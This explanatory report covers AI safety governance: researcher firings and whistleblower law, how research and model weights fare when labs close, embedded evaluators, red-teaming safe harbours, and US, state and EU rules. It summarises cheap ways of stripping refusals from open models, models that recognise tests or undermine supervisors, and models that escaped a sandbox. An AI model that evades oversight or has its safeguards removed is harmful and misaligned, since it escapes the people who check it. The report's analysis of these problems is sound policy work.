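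Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting. She said she had asked for it to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to act. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. The three also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they said nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

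These accounts don't all contradict OpenAI's. Korbak could have been doing his job and still have told METR something he wasn't allowed to share, especially if the rules were changing from week to week. The company may also have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the same sensitive information. But OpenAI has described the policies as clear, while Korbak and Balesni describe new kinds of work for which the rules were unsettled. A copy of the policies in force in August, with their dates, would help settle whether they were clear without revealing any secrets.

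OpenAI had previously fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for alleged leaking. The Information reported that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had shown three outside researchers a document about preparing for advanced AI, after checking it for sensitive material. In both disputes, an employee judged a document safe to share and the company apparently disagreed.

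California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, so OpenAI doesn't have to prove misconduct unless one of the three shows that the real reason was illegal. SB 53 may not help them much. All three probably did the kind of work it covers, but METR and the safety teams at other companies are neither government authorities nor part of OpenAI, and the letter mentions no report to a regulator. Concerns they raised with managers might qualify for protection if they described a specific and substantial danger, but a conversation with an outside evaluator would not, even if the company had invited the evaluator in.

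The three feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR. It has not done so, and in November it announced agreements with METR and three other organisations for assessments inside the company. The effect on other employees is harder to observe, because if staff now hesitate to send evaluators awkward results, METR and others outside the company will not know what they are missing.

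### Coxon, Robinson and general warnings

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a post on X that warned of irresponsible AI development. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had over 115 million views within about a day. Coxon had previously worked at OpenAI, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

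According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and his equity would not have begun to vest for another two. He therefore had no Anthropic shares to lose and, as he pointed out, nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still held equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, but his warning was about the whole industry.

Coxon's warning was broad and contained little evidence outsiders could check. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that a company under pressure would "skip steps in the oversight process". He also said that models routinely recognise when they are being tested, which laboratories had already reported. A researcher can express opinions and repeat public facts like these without breaching a confidentiality agreement. If Coxon had supported his case with unpublished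 test results, Anthropic could have sued him, and SB 53 would not have protected a post on X.

Other people can make a general warning more credible. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger still worked there, so Anthropic evidently allows its staff some open disagreement. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, then asked Coxon to testify at a 5 October hearing on AI bills, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026). A city council isn't on SB 53's list of recipients either, so a witness who volunteered confidential details there would take a risk.

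David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026. If OpenAI keeps the promises it made in 2024, someone in his position can criticise the company without losing vested equity. Kokotajlo could not count on that when he left. The duty of confidentiality has not changed, so both men were free to say they were worried but not to publish the internal evidence that might have shown whether they were right.

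### Secrets and warnings

Confidentiality can protect safety by keeping a recipe such as Tarn's stripping method away from criminals. A laboratory also needs to be able to show its safety staff unreleased models and embarrassing results. If it expects them to publish whatever alarms them, it will probably show them less, and they will miss more problems.

But the same confidentiality clause usually covers both training methods and signs of danger. Tarn's contracts forbid its researchers to describe the warning sign they found in its training logs. The company also decides what counts as confidential, and because it benefits from silence, it may be tempted to include evidence of its own carelessness.

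In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies proposed a compromise in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to create an anonymous way to raise risk-related concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Until that existed, they wrote, companies should not punish people who published risk-related confidential information after other routes had failed. They accepted that trade secrets deserved protection. But publication can't be undone, and a sincere employee may still be wrong about the danger or careless about what they reveal.

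Widening the list of people who may receive a secret is safer than letting each employee decide what is safe to publish. A regulator or an approved evaluator can have its own duty of confidentiality, so an employee could give it the full evidence without publishing a method others could copy. SB 53 would have covered Korbak's conversations with METR if lawmakers had put independent evaluators on its list of permitted recipients. Recipients would need the expertise to understand a training log and the security to store one, and a state attorney general's office may have neither. Public disclosure would remain a last resort for cases where the authorities have failed to act, roughly as it is in the EU.

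Extending SB 53 to former employees and contractors seems easier to justify. People who leave still know what they knew in the job, and may be more willing to report it. The main drawback is that some former employees hold grudges, but so do some current ones, and an attorney general can dismiss a weak complaint.

Even a wider whistleblower law would not protect the five researchers who know about Tarn's warning sign if they shared it. These laws cover people who report wrongdoing or danger, and the five have nobody to accuse. Their discovery is useful but belongs to a bankrupt company. The trustee could solve the problem with a short letter permitting them to share the discovery with other laboratories' safety teams, but one of the five would have to ask for the letter. Creditors would lose little, since a buyer is unlikely to pay much for the finding.

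## Safety research continued outside the large laboratories

The five people who know about Tarn's warning sign can keep working on it without joining another AI company, because universities, non-profits and grant-funded individuals also do AI safety research. They usually have less money, weaker security and less access to leading models than the large laboratories, and the institutions among them can also close.

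### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, and it became one of the first academic centres to study the risks of advanced AI. It had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, which oversaw the institute.

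FHI never spent a large part of that money. Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the Faculty had little capacity to process new appointments and froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. One administrator counted 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. In late 2023 the Faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg, who worked at FHI, warns that his account is not impartial and admits that the institute put too little effort into university politics.

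FHI's slow decline gave people time to move their projects. Its largest team, which studied AI governance, left in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Robert Long, who had led a programme on whether AI systems could be sentient, co-founded the non-profit Eleos AI to continue that work. Owain Evans, another former FHI researcher, now runs Truthful AI, a small group that took part in the 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o gave hostile answers after fine-tuning on insecure code. Sandberg especially regrets losing the junior researchers, who left during the freeze.

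The Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) papers were harder to move than its people, because FHI lost the ability to update its website in 2022. A newer site hosts FHI's *Archived Papers*, which gathers 26 technical reports and 13 other papers that were unavailable elsewhere or very difficult to find. FHI mostly produced text that it wanted people to read, so the archive needs little money and no security, whereas an archive of model weights or tests for dangerous abilities would need both.

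### Agent foundations after MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley ran a small team on *agent foundations*, the mathematics of how an ideal decision-maker should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about. The team's best-known result, from 2016, describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. By 2024 MIRI's leaders had turned to persuading governments and the public to stop frontier AI development.

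MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that the team would be "parting ways" with MIRI at the end of the month and continuing as independent researchers. Abram Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team. In August he had been out of a job for over a month and had no grant. He had also lost much of his research time in the first half of the year to the discussions that led to the decision, and then to grant and job applications.

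Demski lost months of work, even though this kind of research should be among the easiest to continue alone because it needs no chips, unreleased models or confidential data.

### Leaving a laboratory for METR

In September 2026 Joe Benton left Anthropic and Josh Engels left Google to join METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. At Anthropic, Benton had helped design tests of whether a model could secretly undermine the people supervising it. METR assesses similar risks at several companies, so Benton can apply that experience to more than one developer's models. Someone who has worked inside a laboratory also knows which records exist and whom to ask for them.

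Researchers may also leave a company because it restricts what they can publish. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind in 2025. He wrote in *career update* that getting papers approved had become considerably more difficult since he joined, and that he could no longer do the work he thought most important. But he moved to Anthropic, so he apparently still wanted to work at a company, but one with different leaders.

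An evaluator has no product to sell and can publish results that would embarrass a developer. But hiring from developers creates conflicts of interest, because former employees may have to judge friends, old projects or a company whose shares they still hold. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules for outside assessors that include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

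### What independent researchers depend on

An independent researcher without savings needs grants, which often last a year or less. Sandberg concludes from FHI's experience that long-term funding with few restrictions on the topic is worth more than a large sum. Short grants push people towards projects that will produce something in time for the next application, and a useful negative result may not be enough to win another grant.

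Open-weight models are the most dependable material, because researchers can keep their own copies, examine the models' internal activity, retrain them and repeat someone else's experiment exactly. But the best ones are some months behind the leading closed models, and most come without the training data and logs that researchers would need to trace how a behaviour arose. The five researchers from Tarn could therefore look for their warning sign only in the few models published with logs, such as the K2 Team's.

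Independent researchers who study a closed model usually pay for access like any other customer, and the developer can cancel their accounts. In September 2024 OpenAI warned users whose prompts seemed to probe the hidden reasoning of its new o1 model. One of these users was Marco Figueroa, who managed a Mozilla programme that paid people for finding flaws in AI systems. He complained that the warning hindered his safety research.

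Independent researchers depend on volunteers to check their work. Inside a laboratory, a colleague who helped train the model can point out that a surprising result comes from a known bug. An independent researcher may get comments on an online forum or from a conference's unpaid referees, but few of these people can look at a closed model's training data.

### A safe harbour for testing

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and argued that terms written to stop misuse also discouraged honest testing. To find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it, which may break the rules. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen's account after he showed that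 its image generator could reproduce scenes from films.

The proposal has two parts:

1. Under a *legal safe harbour*, the company promises not to sue over good-faith research if the researcher follows its rules on reporting flaws and protecting people's privacy.
2. Under a *technical safe harbour*, the company also protects these researchers from losing their accounts. It could let universities or other trusted bodies approve them in advance, or give them a fair appeal after a suspension.

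Companies can object that a criminal could pose as a researcher. Under the proposal, protection depends on conduct, so a person who sold a working attack would get none, whatever they had called themselves. The model's ordinary safeguards also stay in place. These measures only partly meet the objection, because a company might not discover the deception until after the harm. Approving researchers in advance favours people with a university post over independents.

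Software companies have long made similar promises to people who report security holes. Several AI companies had done the same by 2024, but their promises generally didn't cover attempts to make a model produce harmful answers. Some have since invited such attempts through bounties. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would defeat its biological safeguards on ten test questions, but it chose the participants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so they weren't free to publish what they found.

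In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it and make limited exceptions to its terms of service. The protection covers only that company's systems. Protection against losing an account seems to have spread more slowly than promises not to sue, although a ban is the more likely penalty. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to create an exemption for this kind of research, partly because the main obstacles were accounts and terms of service, which an exemption would not have changed.

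All of these are voluntary policies, which a company or a later buyer of its models could drop for any new tests.

### Working inside the company

Even a researcher with a secure account sees only the released model. Apollo Research, a non-profit-style evaluator that looks for scheming by AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at this stage is often too late. A model might cause serious harm while its developer uses it internally, long before release. The danger may also depend on how the company monitors the model and responds to warnings, which outsiders cannot test. Apollo cites the Hugging Face break-in, which happened well before the final version that outside testers would have received.

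In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

In September, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman each promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The contracts that followed differ considerably.

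| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Training, evaluations and internal use, within set limits | A handful of models, selected evaluations and records |
| Company's control over reports | No veto, but can require some redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays | Can seek redactions; bars results on internal-only models |

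EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Its power to redact is meant to be narrow, but it has been broader in METR's other work there. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected the findings.

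On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, while Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

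The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but the published report won't include any problems it finds there. The complete version goes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. That is more useful than a secret report to the project's managers, but outsiders must still rely on the committee to act.

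Critics of the OpenAI programme have focused on access to people. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work.

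A written list of approved contacts can help employees by making the limits on outside communication clearer. It might have done so for Korbak, who says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR. But the list also lets the company see who has been talking, which is likely to deter the people with the most awkward things to report.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to the deal. Without that right, people could mistake a narrow assessment for a thorough one.

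### Independence and security

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

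The point about authority is hard to dispute. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and the bank can't remove them. The social ties are also a concern, though METR's November review suggests that they haven't stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is only one review, and a finding that required Anthropic to stop a profitable project would be a harder test.

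Small organisations also have to guard against theft. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill in credits. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake, but failed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

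Working on a laboratory's own machines reduces that risk because confidential files never have to leave the building, but it also gives the company control over the evaluators' tools. For theory, or for experiments on models that anyone can download, the freedom of working outside seems well worth the loss of supervision. Studying an unreleased model or a set of pathogen questions requires protection that few people can provide at home.

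### Who checks hazardous research?

Researchers at a laboratory may need several colleagues' approval before they publish a method for removing a model's safeguards. University ethics boards are unlikely to provide a similar check, because they mainly protect human subjects and an experiment on a downloaded model usually has none. Under the US rules for federally funded human research, boards also should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Independent researchers normally have no ethics board.

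Funders can fill part of this gap by attaching conditions to their money. Stanford University's AI institute tried this with an Ethics and Society Review, which applicants had to complete before receiving a grant. They described how their project might harm society and what they would do about it, and a panel could ask for changes. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that the panel had reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The researchers gave these answers to the university that ran the review, and the survey doesn't show whether they later did what they had promised.

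Government funders have gone further in biology. A US policy issued in May 2024 made oversight of certain dangerous experiments a condition of federal funding, but it only encouraged institutions to oversee computer models that might help design a dangerous pathogen. A year later, an executive order called for replacing the policy.

A funder loses most of its influence after the last payment, and some hazardous work needs very little money. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safeguards from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, using one graphics chip and less than $200. They did not release the altered weights.

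### Policies on withholding findings

Some groups have written rules for deciding what to share. MIRI announced in 2018 that most of its new results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. It feared that some results would help developers build more capable AI before anyone could make it safe. Conjecture, an AI company in London, published a policy in 2022 that sorted information into secret, private and public, with named people controlling access to the secrets.

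MIRI seems to have followed its rule, since it published little about the research programme it began in 2017. In late 2020 it told supporters that the programme had largely failed. But outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished work was dangerous, useful or merely unsuccessful, and other researchers may have repeated the same mistakes. Such secrecy is also hard to manage after an organisation closes, because nobody is left to decide when an old result has become safe to share.

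There is less evidence about Conjecture's policy, because outsiders would see nothing if staff followed it perfectly and might not notice a breach either. An organisation could still publish how many findings it reviewed and withheld each year without describing them.

Withholding research also fails if somebody else publishes similar work. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues described a way to remove a model's refusals by finding and suppressing a single pattern in its internal activity. They estimated that this would cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion weights, and they published their code. They argued that this added little risk because people could already remove refusals from open-weight models by fine-tuning. Their work also helped explain how refusals operate. Arditi and Lermen had both worked on their projects through MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers,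 but they did not follow the same rule about what to publish.

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg called a general version of this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. If ten groups independently discover the same dangerous method, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Stuart Armstrong's 2012 paper on the subject is in FHI's archive.

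One remedy is for each group to ask what the others have decided, and to hold back if most of them are holding back. This works only if the groups know about each other. Tarn's three researchers know about each other, but their contracts forbid them to describe the stripping method to anyone else, including a reviewer who could tell them that another group has already published it.

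## Which laws and controls still apply outside an institution

Contracts bar Tarn's three researchers from disclosing the stripping method, but they don't bind someone who discovers it independently. Statutes can bind people who never signed anything, but most of the new AI statutes apply only to companies that train very large models, and they often have no effect once the model changes hands. Older laws on crime, negligence and exports apply to everyone, but they were mostly written for other purposes.

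Three invented cases show how far each rule goes:

- A stranger downloads a leaked model with 65 billion weights, rents a few chips, fine-tunes the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, and uploads the result for anyone to use free of charge.
- A former Tarn researcher applies the stripping method to an open-weight model on a home computer, to find out how much it helps with making a pathogen more harmful. The researcher tells nobody.
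- A company with 15 employees and yearly revenue of $20 million buys Tarn's model from the trustee and sells access to it under its own brand. Suppose Tarn trained the model with 2 × 10^26 operations, an operation being a single addition or multiplication.

### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two thresholds. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases such a model and must report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and only they face the law's penalties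 of up to $1 million per violation.

New York and Illinois have copied most of this. Gluck (2026) writes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds independent audits.

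| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

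Only a few companies may currently meet the thresholds, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. Tarn would have been a frontier developer but not a large one, so California would have required it to publish a transparency report but would not have penalized it for failing to do so.

Neither the company that buys Tarn's model nor the stranger has obligations under SB 53. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the computing power that crosses the threshold, and neither of them did. A draft of the Illinois law expressly addressed people who modify a frontier model, but the definition in the final law omits that wording. Illinois does require a new disclosure statement whenever ownership of a frontier model changes, but only large frontier developers have to file one, so the rule would not apply to the sale of Tarn's model.

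SB 53 may require a developer to publish a transparency report before selling the weights of a cancelled model that the public has never seen. The law's definition of deployment covers giving outsiders a model to use, alter or copy, which, read literally, could include such a sale. This duty may be unintended, and no court appears to have considered the point.

SB 53 is more useful when a company cancels a model but keeps operating. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model, and a large developer must explain in its framework how it secures unreleased weights. The framework therefore covers an archived model for as long as the company remains a large developer.

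If someone steals the archive, however, the company may not have to tell the state. Theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. California decided that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Mission Local, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also reports that OpenAI had no duty to report it. If that incident fell short while a large company was running the models, a quiet theft from a defunct company would too.

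California legislators knowingly left gaps in SB 53. According to an analysis for the State Assembly, they responded to objections by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the computing threshold and dropping a plan for independent audits. The law includes a finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

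### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's thresholds are much lower. The European Commission generally treats a model that can produce text, speech, images or video as *general-purpose* if its training took more than 10^23 operations. If training took more than 10^25, the Act presumes that the model poses *systemic risk*, and the provider must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act sets no revenue threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

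A provider is someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If they can't find out how much that was, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

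The stranger is far below this threshold. Meta trained the 65-billion-weight LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the computing power needed for ordinary training rises in proportion to the number of tokens. To become a provider, the stranger would have to fine-tune it on about 470 billion tokens, a third as many. Removing a model's refusals might take 10 million, some 47,000 times fewer. The test suits a company that builds substantially on another's model, but the modifications that need the least computing power can be among the most dangerous.

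The Act does not apply to the former Tarn researcher either, because it exempts models developed solely for scientific research and the researcher is not offering their model to anyone.

The buyer's position is less certain. It did not develop Tarn's model or order its development, so it could argue that it isn't the provider. The Commission would probably answer that a company becomes the provider by selling a model under its own brand. The Act explicitly says this about high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants: anyone who puts their name on one already on the market becomes its provider. If the same is true of general-purpose models, the 15 employees must meet all of the Act's requirements for systemic risk, while in California they would not even have to publish a transparency report.

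Article 18 of the EU AI Act is one of the few rules that cover a company's closure. The provider of a high-risk system must keep its technical documentation, quality records and declaration of conformity available to the authorities for ten years after the system reaches the market. If the provider goes bankrupt or closes sooner, the member state where it was based must have rules that keep these documents available for the rest of the ten years. Article 18 doesn't require anyone to keep the model's weights, so investigators might have a full description of a system that nobody can run any more. It doesn't apply to general-purpose models as such. In 2026, EU lawmakers moved to postpone most of the high-risk duties until December 2027.

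The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to creating a duty to protect archived weights. Developers that signed its safety chapter promised to protect the weights of a model with systemic risk until they publish or securely delete them. The promise doesn't cover models less capable than one that anyone can already download, which is a sensible way to decide when to stop guarding old weights. A buyer that hasn't signed the code has made no such promise.

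### What hosts and cloud companies must remove

Websites and cloud companies hold many of the copies that outlive a project. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most lawsuits over material their users upload, probably including model files. It doesn't protect them from federal criminal law or copyright claims. Since May 2026, websites have also had to remove intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, but that law doesn't cover the models that make them. Hugging Face may delete a stranger's upload under its own rules, but US law will rarely require it to unless the owner sends a takedown notice.

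The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to give users a way to report illegal material. A host that learns of such material and leaves it up can become liable for it. Removing a model's safeguards doesn't in itself make the model illegal, so a person reporting one would have to identify some other law that the file breaks. British legislation introduced in 2025 covers one narrow category by making it an offence to possess or supply an AI model adapted to produce images of child sexual abuse. It applies to anyone who has the file, even if someone else trained the model.

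Cloud companies rent out the chips for fine-tuning or running a model. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify foreign customers' identities and report those who train powerful models, but it does not appear to have finalised the rule. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have gone further. According to the California Legislature's summary, operators of large computing clusters would have had to follow written policies when customers rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. A stranger renting chips only to fine-tune or run an existing model would have been far below that level.

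Most cloud companies can cut off a customer who breaks their terms of service. This could ruin the company that bought Tarn's model, but the stranger would open another account. The researcher doesn't use a cloud host, so can't be cut off this way.

### Eighteen days offline

The US government can quickly stop access to a hosted model, as it did in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Officials feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards and use the models' hacking abilities. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it could not separate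 foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, ending a standoff that lasted 18 days according to Cyber Security News (2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Fable returned worldwide the next day. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

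The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce often sends companies private letters telling them that a particular export needs a licence, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown explains that the letter treated remote access to a model as an export, although Commerce had said in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software generally is not one. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce the power it had already used in the letter. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

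None of this slowed the shutdown, because Anthropic controlled the only public way to reach the models. If it had published the weights in May, the same letter would have stopped only Anthropic's own servers. Thousands of people, most of them unknown to the government, would have had copies, and such a letter binds only the company that receives it. US export rules also generally exclude software and technology that someone has published without restrictions. It is less clear whether a leak counts as publication.

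*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats control over access to weights as an instrument of governance on a par with formal rules. The June shutdown supports that view, but it also shows that the instrument works only while somebody still controls access. If Tarn had closed with its model running on a rented server, Commerce could have written to the trustee or the cloud company, but it would have had nobody to contact about the engineer's forgotten drive.

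The company that buys Tarn's model would be as easy to shut down as Anthropic was, but less able to survive a shutdown. Fortune reported Anthropic's value as roughly $1 trillion. A firm with $20 million in revenue might not last 18 days without sales.

### Crime, negligence and licences

Criminal law applies to the people in all three invented cases, but it mostly depends on what they intend. It is a US federal crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon. Another federal statute forbids anyone to distribute information on making a weapon of mass destruction if they intend it to help with a violent federal crime, or know that the recipient plans one. Neither law applies to the former Tarn researcher, who has only text on a screen and no plan to harm anyone. Someone who copied the same text from an unlocked computer and sold it to a terrorist would commit a serious crime.

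US export rules control unpublished technology for producing certain listed pathogens. Sharing it with a foreign colleague can count as an export even if both people are in the same room. Published information is generally exempt, so a researcher might need a licence to email a detailed method to one trusted expert in London but not to post it on a public website.

To win a negligence claim, a victim would have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care, failed to meet it and so caused the injury. If a criminal used the stranger's model to write malware, the stranger would argue that the criminal caused the damage. A court might still hold the stranger responsible if the misuse was foreseeable, but someone would have to prove which model wrote the malware and who had uploaded it. Even then, the stranger probably couldn't pay for the damage. The company that bought Tarn's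 model has a known address and perhaps insurance, so a lawyer would choose to sue it.

The stranger never accepted a licence, but the researcher accepted the open-weight model's licence, which may well forbid work on biological weapons. To enforce it, the developer would have to discover the breach and decide to sue. Whoever owns Tarn's trade secrets could also object to the researcher's use of Tarn's secret method, but only if they found out about it.

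### European product liability

The new EU directive on defective products applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The harm can include death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. A product can be defective because the manufacturer failed to supply a security update while it still controlled the product.

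The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The stranger's free upload would probably qualify. If a business then built the model into a paid product, the business, not the stranger, would be liable for any defect. If the stranger started charging for the model, they could count as a manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it. The directive also excludes pure information, including "mere source code", and someone will eventually argue that this exclusion covers a bare file of weights.

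Under the directive, the company that bought Tarn's model would be a manufacturer because it sells the model under its own name. It would be liable for defects that Tarn created, even if nobody still at either company understood them. This liability gives a buyer a strong reason to demand Tarn's test results before the sale, and makes the directive one of the few rules that become more useful to victims when a model changes owners.

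If no buyer appears, victims will find it harder to get compensation. They can claim against an importer or, in some circumstances, a distributor or online marketplace. The directive also addresses liable companies that are insolvent or "have ceased to exist", but only by permitting member states to set up compensation schemes for their victims, preferably without public money. Someone harmed by a defunct company's chatbot in 2030 may therefore have a valid claim but receive nothing. A claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

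### Regulate companies, models, computing power or uses?

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should regulate the largest developers as companies. Rules about individual models can miss much of the danger, which comes from how a company works, including how it uses models internally and protects its secrets. A company-based rule also spares small firms and academics. The states have largely followed this approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should be required to publish safety frameworks, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency on the grounds that AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

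These reasons are good while the company exists, but once it closes, no one is left to follow its framework. If a small firm buys the weights, a rule meant to exempt small firms also covers that buyer, even though it now holds a frontier model.

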